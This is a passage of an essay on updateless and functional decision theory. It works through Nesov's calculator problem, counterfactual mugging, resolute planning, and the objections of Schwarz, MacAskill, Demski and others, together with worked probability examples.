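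One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying feel more natural. A prize company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most of those who replied thought you owe Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others objected that you have to go on living next door to Bob, and that you'd like him to do the same again. Bob also never made the prize depend on whether you would repay him. The example shows that people can feel bound by a good bet that lost, but it mixes the strange reason for paying with several ordinary ones.

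### How the calculator differs

The link didn't satisfy prase, who said that in the mugging an agent's reward depends on what it would do in a hypothetical situation, whereas Nesov had ruled out any influence from the counterfactual person in the calculator problem.

That is true for the agent who sees "even", but it is also true for the person who sees tails, since nobody on the heads side can do anything for them. The two puzzles have the same structure. The heads person's $10,000 depends on what they would have done on tails, and the "odd" person's test result depends on what they would have commanded after "even".

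They differ in price. Paying Omega costs $100, while the command "odd" costs the agent nothing, because its own sheet reads "even" and is right 99% of the time whatever it says about the other one. We can remove the difference by adding a fee. Suppose a right answer is worth $1,000, and Omega charges $100 for the command "odd" and nothing for "even". Judged by the prior, "odd" gets 0.49 more sheets right on average, which is worth $490, and the agent pays the fee only when the display reads "even":

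$490 − 0.5 × $100 = $440

A UDT agent would pay the fee, or any other fee below $980. The fee makes the calculator problem a counterfactual mugging. If there is no fee, the answer depends on whether the agent cares about the other sheet and, if it does, which probabilities it uses there.

Three agents illustrate this. The first cares only about the actual world. The second still cares about worlds that its observations have ruled out, but updates its beliefs about facts that all the worlds share. The third never updates.

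| Agent | Mugging, after tails | Calculator, after "even" (no fee) |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the actual world | Refuses | Has no preference |
| Cares about other worlds, but updates | Pays | "Even", or a tie |
| Never updates | Pays | "Odd" |

The agent in the middle row pays in the mugging because seeing tails tells it nothing new about the heads worlds, where the coin landed heads by definition. With the calculator, it has learned something that seems to apply everywhere, since Q has the same parity in every world. If it thinks of the other sheet as a single sheet, it commands "even" at 99 to 1. If it also counts how many worlds its command reaches, as FAWS did, it ends with a tie. (With a digit of pi in place of the coin, it would refuse to pay as well.)

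So the mugging separates agents that care about other worlds from those that don't, while the calculator problem separates two agents that both care. Someone whose natural answer is "whatever" belongs in the top row, and their only objection to "odd" is that it is pointless.

Even an agent in the top row wouldn't have said "whatever" before it looked. It didn't yet know what its display would show, so the "odd" side might have been the actual world. Although it cares only about its own world, it would have preferred the policy that scores 0.99 to the one that scores 0.50.

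### Keeping to a plan

The main argument for following the policy you would have chosen beforehand is that an agent that updates can make a plan, look at the display, and no longer want to carry the plan out, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened.

If $1,000 is at stake, an agent that expects to command "even" should be willing, before using the calculator, to pay up to $490 for a device that forces it to say "odd". An agent that can stick to its plan doesn't need to buy the device.

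Updating can also make information worthless or even harmful. Under Nesov's rule, an agent that commands "even" does no better than by guessing, so it shouldn't pay anything for a calculator that is right 99% of the time. In prase's version, where each side commands the other's sheet, an agent that imposes its own reading gets only 1% of sheets right. Covering the display so that the agent gave the same answer every time would raise that to 50%, so the agent should be willing to pay $490 for the cover.

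Yudkowsky made the general point in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He argued that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning things, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted.

Philosophers and economists had argued about plans of this kind well before UDT. They distinguish three kinds of planner. A *naive* planner makes the plan that looks best, then abandons it when something else looks better. A *sophisticated* planner predicts what it will want later and considers only plans that it will carry out. A *resolute* planner makes the best plan and carries it out because it planned to. Edward McClennen defended resolute planning in a 1990 book.

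A year before that, the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than choose between them. One child wins, and the other argues that their mother still prefers a toss to handing the treat over, so she should toss again. She answers that the losing child has already had a chance. Machina argued that a risk someone has already run can still affect what they should do next.

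Unlike the calculator agent, the mother cares about the fairness of the whole procedure, so her values connect what happens after one result with what could have happened after the other. The agent only counts correct sheets, and it has to consider the other display because Omega's prediction connects the two.

In the discussion of Soto's post, Sylvester Kollin pointed out that a sophisticated planner refuses the mugger and is still perfectly consistent, because it never planned to pay. Wei Dai answered that such a planner doesn't endorse its own way of deciding, since it would turn itself into an agent that pays if it could rewrite itself before the toss. Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if it always acts as its resolute version would. Kollin thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, because someone who rejects resolute choice has no reason to want that kind of stability.

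Kollin seems right about the word "consistent". Without a fee, though, the calculator agent in the top row can stick to its plan more easily than the person facing the mugger. A sophisticated planner that cares only about its own world can predict that it won't mind which command it gives, so it can plan to say "odd" and trust itself to do so. It would be tempted to break the plan only if there were a fee, or if it believed the other sheet should say "even".

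### Judging an act by its policy

The most detailed objections come from philosophers criticizing *functional decision theory* (FDT), a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible output, and counts that output's effects everywhere they occur, including inside predictors.

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, and explained his doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose someone threatens to reveal a ruinous secret about you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people and rarely targets those who would refuse, so FDT tells you not to pay. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

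Defenders of FDT reply that its followers do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on what you compare. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better if you also count how often each group gets threatened. He thinks a good theory should give good results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

By that standard, the calculator agent that says "odd" does no worse than anyone else. Among all agents who have seen "even", regardless of how they got there, those who command "odd" score 0.99 on their own sheets, and so do those who command "even". Schwarz's scoring therefore gives no reason to prefer either answer.

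Schwarz also doubts that FDT would have an advantage in every environment, since someone might punish people for following it. Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* had imagined something similar, a being called No-mega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, refusing is worth $10,000 × p and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), so you should pay if p is below about a third. UDT can handle this calculation. But one of Schwarz's commenters argued that no theory could protect its followers against a being that punishes them for holding it, whatever they choose.

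In Schwarz's strangest example, you know that having a child would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells you to have one. Schwarz concludes that people who follow FDT live worse lives in this situation than people who consider only what their choice will cause. A commenter replied that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned the same way, because a first ancestor would have had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz had only meant that the father probably reasoned this way, and he still couldn't see any sense in which FDT did better.

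Schwarz suggests making agents resist blackmail by changing what they want. A proud person who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay will refuse without needing a new decision theory. We could try the same with the calculator agent, but making it care about the other sheet isn't enough, since the agent in the middle row of the table cares about that sheet and may still overrule the calculator there. It would need a more specific desire, such as wanting every sheet to match the calculator in that sheet's world. An agent with that desire says "odd" in Nesov's problem. It would also say "odd" if Q came from the family of formulas that are Even 995 times in 1,000, where UDT says "even".

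### The possibility of being the prediction

One reply to Schwarz would give even a purely self-interested agent a reason to say "odd". According to this reply, the person receiving the threat may be only a version that the blackmailer is imagining in order to predict what the real person will do.

Suppose Omega makes its predictions by running a copy of the agent and showing it a simulated display that reads "even". It does this only in worlds where the real display reads "odd". An agent that sees "even" then has to consider four cases:

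| | Q is Even | Q is Odd |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is real, and its display reads "even"** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **The agent is a copy, and the real display reads "odd"** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the copy, its confidence in Even is only 0.5. It still writes "even" on its own sheet, because that answer matters only if it is real, in which case Q is probably Even. It says "odd" for the other sheet, because its command matters only if it is a copy, and then Q is Odd 99 times in 100. These are the answers UDT recommends, even though the agent has updated on everything it knows and cares only about the world it is in.

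This argument depends on how Omega works. Omega might predict the agent by proving a theorem about it, without running anything that could have a point of view. The agent would then be certain that it was real, and the argument would no longer apply. Schwarz said he was sure that he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

### Two questions or one?

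William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) begins with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know for certain what each option will give you, you should take the one that gives you the most. In his example, there are two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. She has left a note explaining this, but according to FDT you should take the left box.

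That policy looks sensible beforehand, because people who would go left almost always find no bomb and save $100. The saving outweighs the risk unless you would value avoiding burning to death at more than $10²⁶. But few people standing in front of the bomb will find this persuasive.

Paying the mugger also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, as does paying Omega's $100 fee for the command "odd". Saying "odd" in Nesov's original problem doesn't violate it if we count only what happens in the agent's own world, because both commands leave the agent with the same thing there. Someone who rejects UDT because of the bomb can therefore still say "odd" in the original problem.

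MacAskill suspects that the two sides are partly answering different questions. We can ask which act is best, or which character, rule or way of deciding is best. A utilitarian may think the right act is whichever does the most good, and also that people do more good by following simple rules. "FDT gets the most utility" could be a claim about agents or about acts, and MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move between the two.

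This suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. It can be true both that "odd" is part of the best policy and that, once the display reads "even", no act is better than any other for the agent's own world. Everyone also agrees that it is better to be someone who would pay the mugger, and that you should commit to paying if you get the chance in time. On this view, the two sides disagree only about whether to call the payment itself rational.

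One version of the truce assigns updateless reasoning to a separate subject, commitment theory, which is about how to bind your future self, whereas decision theory is about which choice is rational. The central idea of commitment theory is one general promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made that promise pays the mugger out of loyalty to their past self, much as they might get up early because they told themselves to the night before. They needn't believe that they are changing the past or helping people in other worlds.

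The calculator agent's past self may never have heard of Omega, in which case it can't have promised anything about the other sheet. The general promise is meant to cover cases the past self didn't foresee. But asking whether a promise can bind you to terms nobody had thought of is much the same as asking whether you should pay the mugger.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, accepts that it may be reasonable to convince yourself in advance to be updateless, but denies that this gives your later self a reason to act that way. The policy is best only according to the prior, which your later self no longer holds. DiGiovanni says that if you regret what your later self does, the fault lies with your earlier self for failing to bind it. In the calculator problem, the comparison of 0.99 with 0.50 describes the agent's prospects before it looked, and the agent can't use it afterward without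 assuming that the prior still counts.

An agent can also be updateless without caring about other worlds. A proposal from 2010 treats the agent as a strict follower of duty. Its builder gave it a fixed formula for scoring acts, and it wants only to do the act with the highest score in the one world that exists. When it pays the mugger, it is content because it has done the right thing. When it says "odd", it isn't helping anybody on the "odd" side. The behaviour therefore doesn't require belief in other worlds, but the proposal explains only why a builder would choose the formula, not why a person should follow it.

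Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, rejects the truce. He objects to treating a decision problem as just a moment in which an agent has certain beliefs and a list of actions to choose from. That picture suits someone giving advice, but Demski would rather think like a designer, for whom a decision problem is a process that takes in any way of deciding and returns a record of what happened and how good it was. It may apply that way of deciding more than once, or to a display that isn't there. Nesov's problem is a process of this kind, and it returns 0.50 for agents that command "even" and 0.99 for agents that command "odd".

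The designer's view also shows when a complaint about a theory is unfair. Suppose there are two transparent boxes, and the small one contains some money. Omega fills the large one if and only if it predicts that you would leave the small one behind even if you saw that the large one was empty. An agent that would leave the small box never sees the large one empty, so nobody can put that agent in the situation where leaving the money seems mad.

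Demski's other argument is about what an agent is. An animal's heart, teeth and habits serve common purposes, and he thinks that an agent's decisions should too, and that good advice shouldn't set them against each other. One test he considers is whether another way of deciding would be better by the standards the agent has when making one of its decisions, and no worse by the standards it has when making any of the others.

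In prase's version, the agent that imposes its reading fails this test badly. If each side cares about its own sheet, both would gain by leaving the other's sheet alone. In Nesov's version, only the "even" side makes a decision, but the same idea applies if we count the interests of the person who saw "odd". If the "even" side changes its command from "even" to "odd", it loses nothing, and the "odd" side gets the answer it would have written itself. The test is less helpful if the agent who saw "even" wants the other sheet to be right and believes that Q is Even, because it will think the change makes things worse.

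If the tails side of the mugging cares only about its own world, however, the test doesn't require it to pay, because paying leaves it $100 worse off by its own standards. Demski accepts this. He allows for an agent that wants good outcomes in the real world, whichever that turns out to be, and that may refuse the mugger without internal conflict. He says this part of his view isn't fully worked out, but it allows someone to say "odd" to Omega and still keep the $100.

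### Which prior?

Demski also concedes that UDT has a drawback that rival theories don't have. An agent that updates needs only its present beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, which someone has to specify.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* points out that the calculation giving $4,950 in the mugging assigns each side of the coin a probability of 0.5, but by the time you hear about the game, the coin has landed and Omega has told you the result. The calculator agent, too, may never have known about Omega while it was still at 50/50, as its own calculation assumes. If it first hears of Omega after reading the display, it has to imagine an earlier self that already knew about Omega and everything else it knows now, except what the display showed.

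The choice of which earlier self sets the policy can change the answer. Suppose that last year the agent believed a mistaken theorem that 995 out of 1,000 formulas like Q are Even. It found the error in the spring and went back to 50/50. If last year's self sets the policy, p is 0.995, which exceeds the calculator's reliability, so the command should be "even". If this morning's self sets it, the command should be "odd". Going back to last year seems silly because the agent has since corrected a mistake, but UDT has no built-in way to distinguish correcting a mistake from seeing a display, since the agent learns something in both cases.

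LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an attempt to fix this. It says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and that an open-minded version would allow some changes to the prior without a full update on the evidence. The agent could then permanently drop the false theorem and still refuse to update on "even". Somebody has to decide which changes to allow, and they would have to exclude the calculator reading.

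Soto agrees with Yudkowsky that an updateless agent can learn, since it can decide in advance whether to let its later actions depend on what it finds out. But he thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. Letting its actions depend on more information helps the agent respond well to events, though it can also let others exploit it. No amount of dependence is best under every prior, so agents with different priors will choose differently.

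The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If I expect you to give way to anyone who has firmly committed to driving straight, I should commit first. If your prior leads you to expect the same of me, we both commit and crash. Each of us followed the policy that looked best in advance, but more thought before committing might have saved us both. A related discussion, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, considers the reply that a good prior would already allow for its own gaps. One participant says that this would help, but that every prior has to end somewhere, well before anyone knows enough to bind themselves for ever.

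The calculator agent doesn't have to worry about this, because Omega gains nothing from the agent's mistakes and both sides accept the four probabilities in the table. If they disagreed about the prior, the argument for "odd" would be only as strong as the reasons for choosing 0.5.

One of Soto's readers favoured the compromise of updating only on mathematics, and only when the agent does the calculation itself. Soto doubted that anyone could sharply separate mathematics from observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that statements divide neatly into those we settle by reasoning and those we settle by looking. Nesov's calculator is a borderline case. An agent that follows the compromise says "odd" if it read the parity of Q from the calculator. If it worked out the parity in its head, with the same chance of error, it no longer has that reason to say "odd".
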